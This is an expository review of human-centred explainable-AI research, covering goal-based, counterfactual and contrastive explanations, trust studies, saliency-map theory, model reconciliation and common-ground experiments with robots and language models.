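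The study did not test whether the explanations were faithful to how a car makes decisions. The people who wrote them were explaining an animation from what they could see, and the researchers acknowledge that none of them was explaining the logic of a driving system. For a real car, the same explanation could be true or false depending on the software. If the software compares possible manoeuvres and heavily penalises any that endanger people, "it stopped to let them cross" is a fair summary. If a neural network has learned to imitate human drivers, the car may have braked because of the painted stripes, in which case it would also have braked at an empty crossing. Removing the pedestrians and keeping the stripes would test this. Gyevnar and colleagues see their results as a reason to build driving systems that plan explicitly towards goals, since the explanations people like would then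 fit how the system works. They also warn that a company could use talk of what the car "wanted" to draw attention away from its own responsibility for an accident.

### When people prefer counterfactuals

Earlier experiments had found that people preferred counterfactual explanations to causal ones. In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023), the system was an app that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving.

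The app used a standard formula based on the person's weight, gender, drinks, drinking time and whether they had eaten. A second version used the same cases and logic, but renamed everything so that the app seemed to judge whether chemicals were safe to handle, a subject participants knew little about.

In the first experiment, 177 people read 16 of the app's decisions. Some read counterfactuals, such as that Zoe would have been over the limit if she had drunk more units of alcohol. The rest read matching causes, such as that Zoe was under the limit because she drank few units. Participants rated the counterfactuals as more helpful, and the kind of explanation accounted for roughly a tenth of the variation in ratings, a large effect for a small change in wording. They then predicted the app's decisions in 16 new cases. Counterfactuals helped no more than causes did, as both groups got about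 66% right for alcohol and 56% for chemicals, compared with 50% for guessing. Gyevnar and colleagues nevertheless cite this work as evidence that counterfactuals help people predict a system.

Celar and Byrne then asked 173 other people to imagine that the new cases described them, and to decide whether they would drive or handle the chemical. This time counterfactuals made people's decisions match the app's more often. Counterfactuals worked better when the app had judged people to be under the limit, but causes worked better when it had judged them to be over. The better explanation each time mentioned being over the limit, so mentioning danger may matter more than whether the explanation is counterfactual or causal. The preference for counterfactuals was weaker in this experiment and fell just short of statistical significance (p = .068), although the rating task was the same as before.

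In two final experiments the researchers reversed every decision and explanation, so that the app might claim someone was over the limit because they had drunk so little. Participants no longer preferred counterfactuals, and neither kind of explanation changed how likely they were to go along with the app. Knowing the subject did protect them. They found the reversed explanations much less helpful for alcohol than for chemicals, and their answers matched the faulty app's only 42% or 43% of the time for alcohol, compared with 52% or 53% for chemicals, which is about what guessing would produce.

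These experiments show that people can prefer a counterfactual to a cause, but they didn't include explanations by goals, which the same people might have liked even better. The two wordings also differed slightly in content. "If she had drunk more" makes it explicit that drinking more would have put her over the limit, which readers have to infer from "because she drank few units".

### Loans and advertisements

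Counterfactuals are less popular in other settings. In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021) had people choose between two explanations for a targeted advertisement or a loan decision. One was a counterfactual, and the other ranked the factors that had contributed most to the decision. Some rankings listed only factors supporting the decision, while others also listed factors against it.

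For advertisements, the 216 participants in the first study preferred the rankings that listed only factors in favour. Based on the average preference scores, a typical participant would choose such a ranking over an otherwise similar counterfactual about 77% of the time. For refused loans, preferences did not differ reliably between the formats.

A second study, with 960 people, compared approved and refused loans for laptops and houses. After a refusal, participants again had no clear preference. After an approval, they disliked counterfactuals and, judging by the scores, would choose the more popular kind of ranking 83% to 86% of the time. Ramon and colleagues had predicted this pattern. Refused applicants learn from a counterfactual how they could have got the money, while successful applicants learn how they could have lost it.

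The participants chose on behalf of a fictitious person, so they had nothing at stake. The formats also differed in several ways at once, because the rankings were visual and could include numbers, while the counterfactuals were sentences, sometimes with a double negative. The contrast between granted and refused loans is still informative, because both used the same formats.

People in this study mostly preferred explanations with six factors to explanations with three. In the driving study, answers that mentioned more causes also scored higher. Both results seem to conflict with the norm of selectivity, by which people pick out one or two causes. People may want more causes in the explanations they receive than in those they give, or six factors may still count as few.

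### Whether the kind of system decides it

Gyevnar and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile their result with the alcohol experiments. People can think of a simple app that applies a formula as a rule with a threshold, but a car moving through traffic looks like an agent, so they want to know what it is trying to do. On this view, explanations by goals suit agent-like systems, and counterfactuals suit simple systems that follow rules.

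None of these studies tests the idea, though it is plausible, because none showed people both kinds of system with the same choice of explanations. Celar and Byrne compared counterfactuals with causes, Ramon and colleagues compared counterfactuals with rankings, and only the driving study included goals. The loan results also count against a simple version of the idea, since people's liking for counterfactuals changed with the outcome while the kind of decision stayed the same.

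Explanations by goals can satisfy people even when the system isn't much like an agent. Tomaino, Abdulhalim and colleagues (2020), in *Denied by an (Unexplainable) Algorithm*, ran a field experiment with a technology firm and several online experiments on customers' reactions to algorithmic decisions. In INSEAD Knowledge's *How to Appease Your Customers After Your Algorithm Rejects Them*, members of the team report that rejected customers can find an algorithm's purpose just as meaningful as an account of how it works. The bank's sentence about avoiding loans that people may be unable to repay might therefore satisfy applicants, though it gives them almost nothing to act on. Tomaino and colleagues also found that participants saw explanations by goals as fair even when the algorithm pursued a fair goal by unfair means, which is a drawback for customers with a legitimate complaint.

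How people want to use an explanation may account for the results at least as well as the kind of system does. Raters in the driving study only watched the car, so they had no use for knowing that it would have driven past an empty crossing. Participants in the alcohol experiments knew from a practice round that they would soon have to judge new cases, so learning where the limit lay helped them. Refused applicants, unlike successful ones, want a different decision next time.

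The two accounts predict different preferences for a person in the driving seat who may have to take over. If preference depends on the kind of system, she should still prefer to hear about the car's goals. If it depends on her task, she should want to know when the car would not have stopped, for instance if a parked van had hidden the pedestrians. An experiment could give drivers one kind of explanation or the other, show them films that include some in which the car is about to make a mistake, and record when they reach for the wheel. This would also measure whether their trust was calibrated, which the rating scale in the driving study could not do.

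## Robots that explain why they did one thing rather than another

Gyevnar and colleagues wanted self-driving cars to plan explicitly towards goals. Programmers have written software that works this way since at least the early 1990s. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent records what it takes to be true (beliefs), what it is meant to achieve (desires) and which plans it is carrying out (intentions). An explanation can come directly from that record, whereas the *Frogger* agent needed a second program to predict what a human player would have said.

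Michael Winikoff and colleagues had written a procedure that answers "Why did you do X?" for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) extended it to "Why did you do X instead of F?", where F is the foil, or the alternative the person asks about. He then tested whether people preferred the new answers and whether they trusted the robot more.

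### From six reasons to two

The example is an agent that wants coffee and can get it in three places. Kitchen coffee is free but poor, and the agent needs a staff card to get it. Coffee from Ann's office is free and decent, but Ann has to be there. Shop coffee is good but costs money. These options form a goal tree, with "get coffee" at the top, the three places below it, and the steps for each place below those. The first step towards kitchen coffee is to get a staff card, where the tree branches again because the agent can use its own card or a colleague's.

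Suppose both cards are available, the agent has money and Ann is out. The agent takes its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. When someone asks why it took its own card, the procedure starts at that action and works up the tree. It collects six factors in all, covering the goals the action served, the conditions that made it possible, the conditions that ruled out other options, and the agent's preferences among the available options.

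| Factor | Why the full explanation includes it | Kept if the foil is the colleague's card? |
|---|---|---|
| I want kitchen coffee | Goal that the action served | No |
| I have my own card | Made the action possible | Yes |
| A staff card is available | Made kitchen coffee possible | No |
| Ann is not in her office | Ruled out office coffee | No |
| I prefer my own card to a colleague's | Preference between open options | Yes |
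| I prefer kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Preference between open options | No |

Naming a foil shortens this list. If the question is "Why your own card instead of your colleague's?", both cards lead to kitchen coffee, so the factors above the choice of card drop out and two remain. The procedure also drops the conditions for any earlier actions because, as Winikoff argues from Grice, someone who asks about this action presumably found nothing odd in the ones before it.

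How much a foil shortens an explanation depends on where it is in the tree. If the person asks why the agent took its card instead of going to the shop, the two paths split at the top, and Winikoff's rules keep all six factors. They keep even Ann's absence, which fails Lipton's Difference Condition because it makes no difference between the kitchen and the shop. When the person names no foil, the procedure combines the answers for every alternative the agent could have started on, which in this example gives all six factors again.

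A contrastive explanation can leave out more when the tree is larger. Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees with at least 20 nodes and compared full and contrastive explanations. Once the full explanation had more than ten factors, the median contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same size however long the full one became.

Both kinds come from the structure that drives the agent, so they are largely faithful. The preferences are the weak point, because the procedure infers them from the choice itself. If two options were open, it treats the agent as preferring the one it took. An agent that chose its own card only because that option came first in its code would still count as preferring it.

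### A pancake robot and a rescue drone

Winikoff recruited adults from an online panel to read about a pancake-making robot and then about drones that help search-and-rescue teams, with three scenarios for each. One group read full explanations of what the system did, another read contrastive explanations, and a third read none. Software produced the explanations from a goal tree, and someone then put them into English by hand.

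After each scenario, participants said whether they trusted the system and whether it had done what it should. Those who had read an explanation also rated its level of detail, their own understanding, and its quality on seven statements. After three scenarios, everyone rated the system from 1 to 5 on six statements about trust. At the end, all three groups saw the full and contrastive explanations side by side and said which they preferred.

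Of the 161 respondents, 30 failed at least one attention check, such as a statement that the system could hypnotise mice. Winikoff excluded another 27 because their answers to the short and long trust questions disagreed. That left 104, and the published averages imply groups of 34 or 35.

| What the system did | Contrastive explanation | What only the full explanation included | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
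| Took ingredients from the cupboard | They are all at home | Not yet collected; wants to collect everything and make pancakes | Contrastive |
| Mixed by hand | No mixer | Wants to make the mix and the pancakes | Contrastive |
| Flipped the pancake with a spatula | Has a spatula | First side is ready; wants to cook and make pancakes | Full |
| Drone flew towards a charging station | Instead of charging: not at the station | Battery is low; supports rescue work; no new requests | Full |
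| Drone handed over supplies | Instead of going to the depot: at the responder's location with undelivered supplies | Its task and goal; battery not low; no new requests | No reliable difference |
| Drone flew towards the depot | Not holding supplies, not at the depot | Its task and goal; supplies undelivered; battery not low; no new requests | No reliable difference |

People had clear preferences in the first four scenarios, with a median one step from neutral, but the direction differed between scenarios. In the last scenario, people split into two camps. The groups didn't differ reliably in their ratings of the explanations' quality or level of detail in any of the six scenarios.

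### Trusting a robot more without liking its explanations better

Median trust was nevertheless higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones, at 3.5 against 3.0 for the pancake robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drones. A half-point difference is equivalent to a typical participant marking three of the six statements one step higher. People trusted the drones more with contrastive explanations, even though they did not reliably prefer them in any of the three scenarios.

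The group that got no explanations had median trust scores of 3.33 for the pancake robot and 3.5 for the drones. These were only a sixth of a point below the contrastive group's, and the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the gap between the contrastive and full-explanation groups may therefore come from full explanations lowering trust, not contrastive ones raising it. Winikoff gives the full-explanation medians as 3.0 and 3.17 in one passage and in the reverse order in another. Either way, they are below the no-explanation medians, but again the difference was not significant.

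Participants' confidence that the system had acted correctly shows the same pattern. In the spatula and charging scenarios, where participants preferred the full explanation to the alternative, people who had read it were less confident than people who had read no explanation. So an explanation that people prefer can still leave them with more doubts than no explanation would.

Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations put people off. He also cites Frank Kaptein and colleagues, who found that explanations made people less likely to follow a system's recommendations, and suspected this was because the explanations told them things they already knew. "I want to make pancakes" certainly tells people nothing new about a pancake robot. A mistake in the full explanations may be a simpler reason for some of the distrust of the drones. In the last two scenarios, the drone's job was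 to deliver supplies, but the full explanations said its task was to guide the first responder. The contrastive explanations didn't mention the task, so they didn't contain the mistake.

Every contrastive explanation was also shorter, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the foil from the effect of length. To separate them, Winikoff would have needed a group that read equally short explanations with the factors picked in some other way.

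The number of tests is another reason for caution. Winikoff compared the contrastive and full groups with 26 tests, two for trust and six each for quality, detail, understanding and correctness, and reports no correction for multiple comparisons. If the kind of explanation made no difference, about one of the 26 would still be significant by chance. Five were significant, three of them with p-values of about .04. The two trust results (p = .009 and .042) remain significant after correcting for those two tests alone, which is defensible because trust was a separate hypothesis, but no result remains significant after correcting for all 26.

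For the comparisons against no explanation, Winikoff did use the Holm correction, which sets a stricter threshold the more tests there are. The correction covered the comparisons among the three groups but apparently not the repetition of those comparisons across six scenarios. Correcting for the scenarios too would raise the p-values for the spatula and charging scenarios from about .01 to just over .06.

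*Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) compared three conditions. Participants rated the robot as more dependable in one condition than in another (p = .047), but the difference was not significant after correction (p = .134). They also rated the explanation as more complete, and that difference remained narrowly significant after correction (p = .046).

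### The wrong foil

Winikoff's explanation is that people sometimes preferred the longer answer because they had a different foil in mind from the one the software used. When the robot flipped the pancake with a spatula, the software's foil was tossing it in the air, and having a spatula explains that choice. But a participant wondering why the robot flipped the pancake now, instead of leaving it in the pan, would want to hear that the first side was ready. The procedure had filtered out that reason because both ways of flipping require it. A contrastive explanation helps only if its foil is the alternative the person has in mind.

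He offers this as a plausible account of the spatula scenario, but did not ask participants what alternative they had thought of. The account fits the charging scenario at least as well. The contrastive explanation there was that the drone flew to the charging station instead of charging because it wasn't at the station yet. Hardly anyone would ask about that, and the explanation leaves out the low battery. Participants preferred the full explanation more strongly here than in any other scenario, even though the contrastive explanation stated its foil openly. Stating the foil is evidently not enough if people were wondering about a different alternative. Winikoff recommends letting users name the foil themselves, which participants in the experiment could not do.

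The filter could also make mistakes harder to notice. Suppose the robot wrongly believes that the first side is ready and flips a raw pancake. The full explanation would include that belief, and anyone looking at the pan could see that it was false. The filtered explanation, "Because I have a spatula", would still be true but wouldn't reveal the mistake. All the robot's actions in the experiment were sensible, so more trust was appropriate there, but the experiment didn't test whether people would trust the robot less when it was wrong.

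### When people want all the causes

Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, varied contrast and selectivity in explanations of an algorithm's decisions about a person. They surveyed 839 people in the United States in 2022 and analysed the answers of 698. Each participant read one of six scenarios: a refused loan, a driving app that predicted a late arrival, a good or bad medical result, or a good or bad film recommendation. Participants then ranked six explanations of the decision.

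| Explanation | What it compares you with | Causes given |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Nothing | All |
| Counterfactual | You, had something been different | Few |
| Contrastive (other person) | Someone with the opposite outcome | Few |
| Contrastive (earlier time) | You, when you had the opposite outcome | Few |
| Similar case, short | Someone with the same outcome | Few |
| Similar case, thorough | Someone with the same outcome | All |

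Across all the scenarios, the complete explanation came first for overall preference, sufficient detail, understandability, usefulness and trust (willingness to act on the system's output). The short similar case came last on all five. Participants found it harder to pick out the important information in the complete explanation than in most of the others, but said it helped them understand the decision the most.

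The contrastive explanations all gave few causes, so they may have ranked lower either because they were contrastive or because they gave few causes. The two similar cases help separate these possibilities, because they use the same type of comparison but list different numbers of causes. The thorough one did better, which suggests that people wanted more causes. The earlier studies of driving and advertising suggested the same.

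The exception was the refused loan, where the counterfactual and the contrast with another person were the most popular and the complete explanation did worse than in other scenarios. This fits Ramon and colleagues' argument that counterfactuals are more useful after a refusal. The contrast with another person did about as well as the complete explanation in the medical scenario with bad news, and so did the contrast with an earlier journey in the late-arrival scenario. Ahn and colleagues say in their discussion that contrastive explanations worked less well for urgent and win-or-lose decisions, but their rankings show the opposite.

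People also differed in whom they were willing to be compared with. In written comments, 14 participants objected to comparisons with other people, and as a group they ranked the counterfactual first. Another 13 wanted no comparisons at all and ranked the complete explanation first, while 17 liked being compared with typical or similar people and ranked the thorough similar case first. These groups are very small, and people would be expected to rank highly what they said they liked, but the results show that an average ranking can hide opposite preferences. More educated participants found the complete explanation more understandable, but most personal traits in the statistical model had weak effects, with standardised coefficients of around 0.1.

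Some participants judged an explanation by whether it gave the cause they already believed in. One wrote about the loan, "Income matters." Others disliked any mention of age, gender or marriage, and one commented that "data they collect on me makes me distrust the system". If the system does use those data, participants have a good reason to trust it less, and a shorter explanation might not have mentioned the data.

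Contrastive explanations did better on trust in the robot experiment, while complete ones did better in the survey. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the robots' full explanations were padded with obvious goals, while the complete explanation of a loan decision lists factors the applicant may not have known counted. The method matters too, since people ranking six explanations side by side in the survey could see what the short ones left out, whereas Winikoff's groups rated trust after reading only one kind. Neither study recorded whether anyone acted on their trust.

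### What a correlation across studies can show

Atf and Lewis (2025) screened 1,305 studies of explainability and trust and pooled 90 of them in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier results. The average correlation between the two was about 0.2, which they call "moderate" in the abstract and "weak" in the results. "Weak" is more accurate, because explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. Someone who is above average on one has roughly a 56% chance of being above average on the other.

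About 78% of the variation between the 90 studies' results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. Even with an average of 0.2, explanations could therefore raise trust considerably in one setting and lower it in another, as the full explanations may have done for Winikoff's robots. Small changes in an explanation's design can also change its effect. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) measured trust by whether people relied on the system, and found that counterfactuals giving a range of values increased reliance compared with no explanation, while those giving a single value had no reliable effect. The benefit of the ranges disappeared when participants could not see some of the key features.

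A correlation also doesn't show what causes what. In an experiment that randomly assigns explanations, a difference in trust must come from the explanations or from chance. But when the same person rates both a system's explainability and their trust in it, a third factor can raise both ratings. Winikoff asked participants how much they trusted technology in general before they read about either system, and their answers correlated at .52 with trust in the pancake robot and at .38 with trust in the drones. People who already trust technology may well rate the explanations more generously too.

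Trust can also affect how people use explanations. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, found that people who trusted the AI more used its explanations more often (r = .26) and the underlying evidence less often (r = −.29). The explanations may have increased their trust, or people who already trusted the system may have been satisfied with an explanation. At least one participant gave distrust as the reason for checking: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

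Even a strong correlation would not show that the trust was deserved, or that human-like explanations increase trust more than other kinds do. A second meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), addresses both questions more directly because it looked at how well people performed their tasks. People did better with AI support that included explanations than with no support, but only slightly better than with the same kind of support without explanations. The type of explanation made no significant difference across studies. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit of adding explanations may be even smaller.

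## Shared reference points between the user and the system

A shared reference point is a piece of common ground against which both the user and the system can understand an explanation. It can be a foil (the alternative that a decision is compared with), an expected outcome, a concept, or the explanation the user would have given for the same decision. When Winikoff's pancake robot explained why it had used a spatula, some people may have had in mind a different foil from the one the robot used, in which case they and the robot lacked a shared reference point.

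*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) presents a mathematical theory in which people expect an AI system to decide as they would. According to the theory, people who see the system's explanation compare it with the explanations they would have given for each possible decision, and conclude that the system made the decision whose explanation matches it most closely.

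### Comparing the system's explanation with one's own

The theory is about saliency maps, pictures that mark how much each part of an image contributed to a program's classification. Suppose a person has to guess whether a program labelled a photograph "toaster" or "quill". She sees a toaster, so she expects the program to have labelled it "toaster". If the saliency map then highlights the area she would have pointed to as a quill, she starts to think the program labelled it "quill".

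Yang and colleagues express this comparison as a likelihood, which falls as the system's map becomes less like the person's own:

p(e | c, x) = λ · exp(−λ · [1 − sim(e, eᴾ)])

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | The image |
| c | A label the program may have chosen, here "toaster" or "quill" |
| e | The saliency map that comes with the program's decision |
| eᴾ | The map the person would draw to justify label c for this image |
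| sim(e, eᴾ) | How far the two maps overlap, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (same pattern) |
| λ | How quickly the likelihood falls as the maps become less alike |
| p(e \| c, x) | How likely the person herself would be to give map e as her explanation for label c |

The researchers calculate similarity by multiplying the two maps pixel by pixel, adding up the products and dividing by the overall size of the maps. The exponential form comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who found that people generalise less from one thing to another as the two become less alike, and that this decline is roughly exponential.

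Bayes' rule then combines the likelihood with what the person believed before she saw the map, P(c | x):

P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) · P(c | x) ÷ Σ p(e | c′, x) · P(c′ | x)

The sum in the second half runs over both labels, so that the two final beliefs add up to 1. With invented numbers and λ = 4, the calculation looks like this:

| | Toaster | Quill |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before seeing the map | 0.70 | 0.30 |
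| Similarity of the program's map to her own | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Likelihood | 4 · exp(−2.8) = 0.24 | 4 · exp(−0.8) = 1.80 |
| Belief × likelihood | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| Belief after seeing the map | 0.24 | 0.76 |

After seeing the map, she thinks "quill" is more likely than "toaster". (A likelihood can be above 1 here because only the ratio between the two likelihoods matters.) If λ were 1 instead of 4, the map would raise her belief in "quill" only to 0.41, and she would still think "toaster" more likely.

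With two labels, how much she changes her mind depends only on the difference between the two similarities. If the program's map is equally unlike both of her own, the likelihoods cancel out and she stays at 70% for "toaster". So a map that resembles nothing she would have drawn leaves her believing that the program agrees with her. That is a problem for anyone trying to faithfully explain a program that classifies images in an unfamiliar way.

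### Predicting a classifier's answers

Yang and colleagues tested the theory with 89 photographs and a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, which had labelled 30 of them correctly and 59 incorrectly. Participants saw each photograph with two labels, one correct and one incorrect, and guessed which one the classifier had chosen. When the classifier had made a mistake, the incorrect label was the one it had chosen. A group of 41 people saw only the photographs and labels, and a group of 46 also saw saliency maps.

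The researchers used the first group's average guesses to represent what people believed before seeing a map. To find out what maps people would have made themselves, they asked 137 others to outline the regions that mattered for one of the labels, and averaged the outlines.

| Correct guesses about the classifier's answer | Without map | With map |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier was right | 86% | 83% |
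| Classifier was wrong | 33% | 47% |

Without a map, people guessed that the classifier had chosen the correct label 73% of the time, although it had done so for only 34% of the photographs. They seem to have assumed that a task they found easy would be easy for the classifier too. The maps made them better at spotting its mistakes, but they still did slightly worse than if they had tossed a coin. For 33 of the 89 photographs, the map made the guesses less accurate.

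The theory reproduced this pattern without information about which photographs the classifier had misclassified. It predicted that the maps would improve guesses about mistakes by 12 percentage points, and the actual improvement was 14. To check whether each part of the theory was needed, the researchers changed one part at a time. They fitted λ on 88 photographs, predicted people's guesses for the remaining one, and repeated this for every photograph.

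| Altered version | Increase in mean squared error | p |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the map and uses only the earlier belief | 0.014 | .006 |
| Adds up raw pixel differences instead of measuring overlap | 0.005 | .02 |
| Uses a likelihood that doesn't fall steadily as the maps become less alike | 0.015 | .003 |

All three versions predicted people's guesses less well than the full theory did, though the choice of similarity measure made only a small difference. Across the 89 photographs, the rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was .86, which is very high for a model with one adjustable parameter.

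Some of that fit comes from people's earlier beliefs, which the researchers measured and fed into the model. Those beliefs alone predict fairly well which photographs people will get right. The correlation for the version that ignores the map would show how well, but Yang and colleagues report only that version's error. They also hadn't planned the correlation analysis in advance, unlike their other tests.

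Another problem is that people drew the outlines under different instructions. Those drawing for the correct label were told only to enclose the object, while those drawing for the foil had to mark what they thought "the robot" had attended to. The first kind of outline shows where the toaster is, but it may not show why someone would call it a toaster.

The experiment measured how well people predict a classifier, not whether they like or trust it, but it suggests how trust could be misplaced. Someone who sees a map like her own will conclude that the classifier gave the same answer she did, and if she is confident in her answer, she will think the classifier was right.

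### How people establish common ground

People can usually clear up a misunderstanding by talking, and the psychologist Herbert Clark studied how they do it. In his account, shared knowledge and assumptions count as common ground only if people also know they share them. He and Susan Brennan called the process of establishing common ground "grounding". One person says something, and the other gives evidence of having understood it, such as a nod, a relevant reply or a question. They move on once they understand each other well enough for their purpose.

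People also try to keep their joint effort low. A speaker will often start with a rough description and improve it if the listener looks puzzled, because composing a perfect description would take longer. In classic experiments, pairs described unfamiliar figures to each other and needed fewer words each time because they had agreed on names for the figures. Pairs sometimes kept these names even when shorter ones became available, as Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) recount in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*.

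A saliency map allows none of this. The participants in Yang and colleagues' experiment couldn't ask why one corner of the photograph was bright, and the classifier couldn't detect that they had misread the map. Researchers who want systems to use common ground therefore have to give those systems some representation of what the user believes.

### Correcting what the user believes

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) describes an approach called model reconciliation. The robot's model, Mᴿ, contains its starting situation, its goal, and what each action requires, what it achieves and how many resources it uses. Mᴿₕ is the user's idea of that model. A plan that is optimal in Mᴿ, meaning that no other plan uses fewer resources, can look wasteful or impossible in Mᴿₕ. An explanation is a set of corrections to Mᴿₕ, called E, that makes the robot's plan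 optimal in Mᴿₕ + E.

One example is a Fetch robot, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may fall over. To move a block, it picks the block up, tucks its arm, drives and puts the block down. A user who doesn't know about the arm will think that tucking it is unnecessary. The robot only needs to tell her that it has to tuck its arm before driving, because she then can't think of a shorter plan.

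Sreedharan and colleagues call the smallest sufficient set of corrections a minimally complete explanation. Their software starts from the user's model and tries single corrections, then pairs, and so on, until the robot's plan is optimal under the corrected model. This is a precise version of selectivity. The user's model determines which causes are worth mentioning, so two users may receive different explanations of the same plan.

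The smallest explanation can stop working when the user learns more. Suppose she reads in a manual that the robot must also crouch before driving. She doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso automatically, so she now expects a separate crouching step, and the plan looks wrong again. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore also define a longer kind of explanation that no further correction can invalidate. Here it would be that tucking the arm makes the robot crouch and that the robot has to crouch before driving.

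In one of their group's studies, participants watched a simulated robot move around a building and judged whether its plans were feasible and as short as possible. They could ask for explanations, which revealed details missing from their floor maps. Most judged the plans correctly and found the explanations easy to understand. In another study, participants gave the explanations themselves. When the researchers asked them to say as little as possible, most of their explanations were minimally complete, so people seem to explain plans this way without being taught.

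The method assumes that the robot has a good idea of what the user believes and that the user is a perfect planner, which Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge isn't always true. The corrections also go only from the robot's model to the user's, which is dangerous when the robot's model is wrong. If the robot's map shows a corridor as open but the user knows that builders closed it last week, the smallest explanation will be "That corridor is open," and the plan will look right to any user who believes it. The user and the robot agree after a successful reconciliation, but they may agree on something false.

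### Why the cake is on the patio

*Finding Uncommon Ground* (Spillner, Zargham and colleagues, 2025) proposes that when a household robot does something its user didn't expect, it should explain itself by citing the facts and rules it used that the user doesn't know or disagrees with. There must be at least one, or the user would have expected the action. The paper calls this part of the robot's knowledge "uncommon ground".

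In their example, a robot has helped to bake a birthday cake that has to stay cool until the evening. The cake is too big for the fridge, so the robot puts it on the patio table. When the user asks why, she already knows that cakes with icing should stay cool. What she needs to hear depends on what she had expected:

- If she expected to find the cake in the fridge, she may not know that it is too big.
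- If she expected it in the hallway, she may not have noticed how cool it is outside.
- If she knows both things, she may simply think that food doesn't belong on a patio, and will want to correct the robot.

The robot can't see which of these is true, so it relies on its history with the user. Each fact or rule gains support when the user states it, when the robot sees her notice or use it, or when the robot has acted on it before and she didn't object. Suppose she told the robot that the cake was for later, and she didn't object the last time it stored something elsewhere because the fridge was too small. Then only the temperature on the patio has no support, so the robot says that it is cool outside.

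A more conventional explanation would report the last step of the robot's reasoning, that the cake had to stay cool and couldn't go in the fridge, so the robot chose another place. This is faithful and easy to follow, but a user who had expected the robot to choose the hallway would be as puzzled as before.

Yang and colleagues' theory holds that people interpret an explanation by its resemblance to their own. An explanation can cite something the user doesn't know and still be consistent with this theory, because she can make sense of the new fact only if she already understands everything around it. She knows what a patio is, what "cool" means and why a cake needs to cool. A good explanation of a surprising act probably needs both a new fact and familiar terms to express it.

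The proposal counts silence as agreement, but a user who didn't object last time may not have noticed where the robot put the food. Spillner and colleagues point out that several facts may have no support at all, and then the robot has to guess. They also warn that in medicine or law, giving everyone the same explanation, or a complete one, may matter more. They haven't tested the proposal with people.

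Buçinca and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. Their system predicted what a person would probably choose and explained how the AI's choice differed from it. People who read these explanations improved more at making such decisions on their own than people who read explanations of the AI's choice alone, and they were no less accurate while they had the AI's help. This approach avoids one problem in the robot study, where the software took its foil from its goal tree and not from a guess about the user. It still depends on correctly predicting what the reader would choose.

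### One word for two concepts

So far, the user and the system have disagreed about facts but used words in the same way. A system that learns its concepts from data may use the same words to mean something else. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) gives the example of a program that accepts a picture of a red sports car. A saliency map highlights the car, but it doesn't show whether the program accepted the picture because it contains a car, because the car is red, or because the car is sporty. In Yang and colleagues' terms, the map could match the user's own map perfectly even if the program used a different concept.

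Explanations in words seem to solve this, since the program can cite "red". But the word helps only if the program's "red" means what the user means by it. Marconato and colleagues suggest imagining a set of knobs, one for each of the user's concepts, and a display of the program's internal values. The user turns the knob for colour and looks at what changes. She can safely give the name "colour" to one of the program's values if two conditions hold:

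1. The value responds to colour alone, so changes in shape or anything else leave it where it was.
2. The value moves in one direction as she turns the knob, so that more of her concept always means more (or always less) of the program's.

Suppose a fruit-sorting machine has a value labelled "red" that is high for round red things and low for long red things. It accepts an apple with the explanation "because it is red", and the user thinks she understands the machine. She then expects it to accept a long red pepper, but it rejects the pepper with the explanation "because it is not red". She will probably suspect a broken camera, although the machine is working as usual and the label is wrong.

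Careful labelling during training doesn't always prevent this. Marconato and colleagues describe a program that learns to recognise the shape and size of a figure on a black background from images labelled with both. Researchers then use the program's values for shape and size to predict whether the figure is nearer the top right or the bottom left corner. Shape and size should be no help with that, but the predictions can be better than chance because the values also contain some information about position. This is called concept leakage. The explanation "because it is large" could then be based on the figure's position, even though it mentions only size. Checking how often the program labels the size correctly wouldn't reveal the problem, because the labels can be right even when the values also contain information about position.

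### Accepting the wrong puzzle piece

People and language models can also use the same words for different objects. In Poelitz and colleagues' benchmark, a "helper" sees a pattern of four blocks and tells a "worker" how to build it from 24 similar-looking pieces. The helper can't see the pieces, and the worker can't see the pattern. If the helper asks for "the pink spiral piece" and there are two, they need to discuss which one the helper means.

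Forty people each did five of these puzzles, including one for practice, with the language model GPT-4.1. Half the people were helpers and half were workers. In half of the pairs, the helper could see the worker's progress, and those pairs completed more puzzles correctly. When human pairs can't see each other's work, they normally make up for it by saying more, but Poelitz and colleagues found no reliable difference in the number of words. Success also didn't improve from puzzle to puzzle, although the same pieces kept coming back. With only 20 people in each condition, the study could have missed a modest improvement.

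In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) noticed that the AI workers often just repeated the helper's description. That sounds like agreement, but it provides no evidence that the worker has chosen the right piece. In a second study, they showed 210 people recorded moves by an AI worker and asked whether they would accept each one. Only 36% of the moves were right. One group read the original messages, and other groups read messages with additions or saw the worker's board.

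The last column of the table shows false trust, the share of accepted moves that were wrong. It is a rough calculation from the acceptance rates and the 36%.

| What people saw | Wrong moves accepted | Right moves accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 78% | 79% | 63% |
| Precise description of the piece added | 57% | 79% | 56% |
| Description, plus doubt on moves the researchers knew were wrong | 36% | 74% | 46% |
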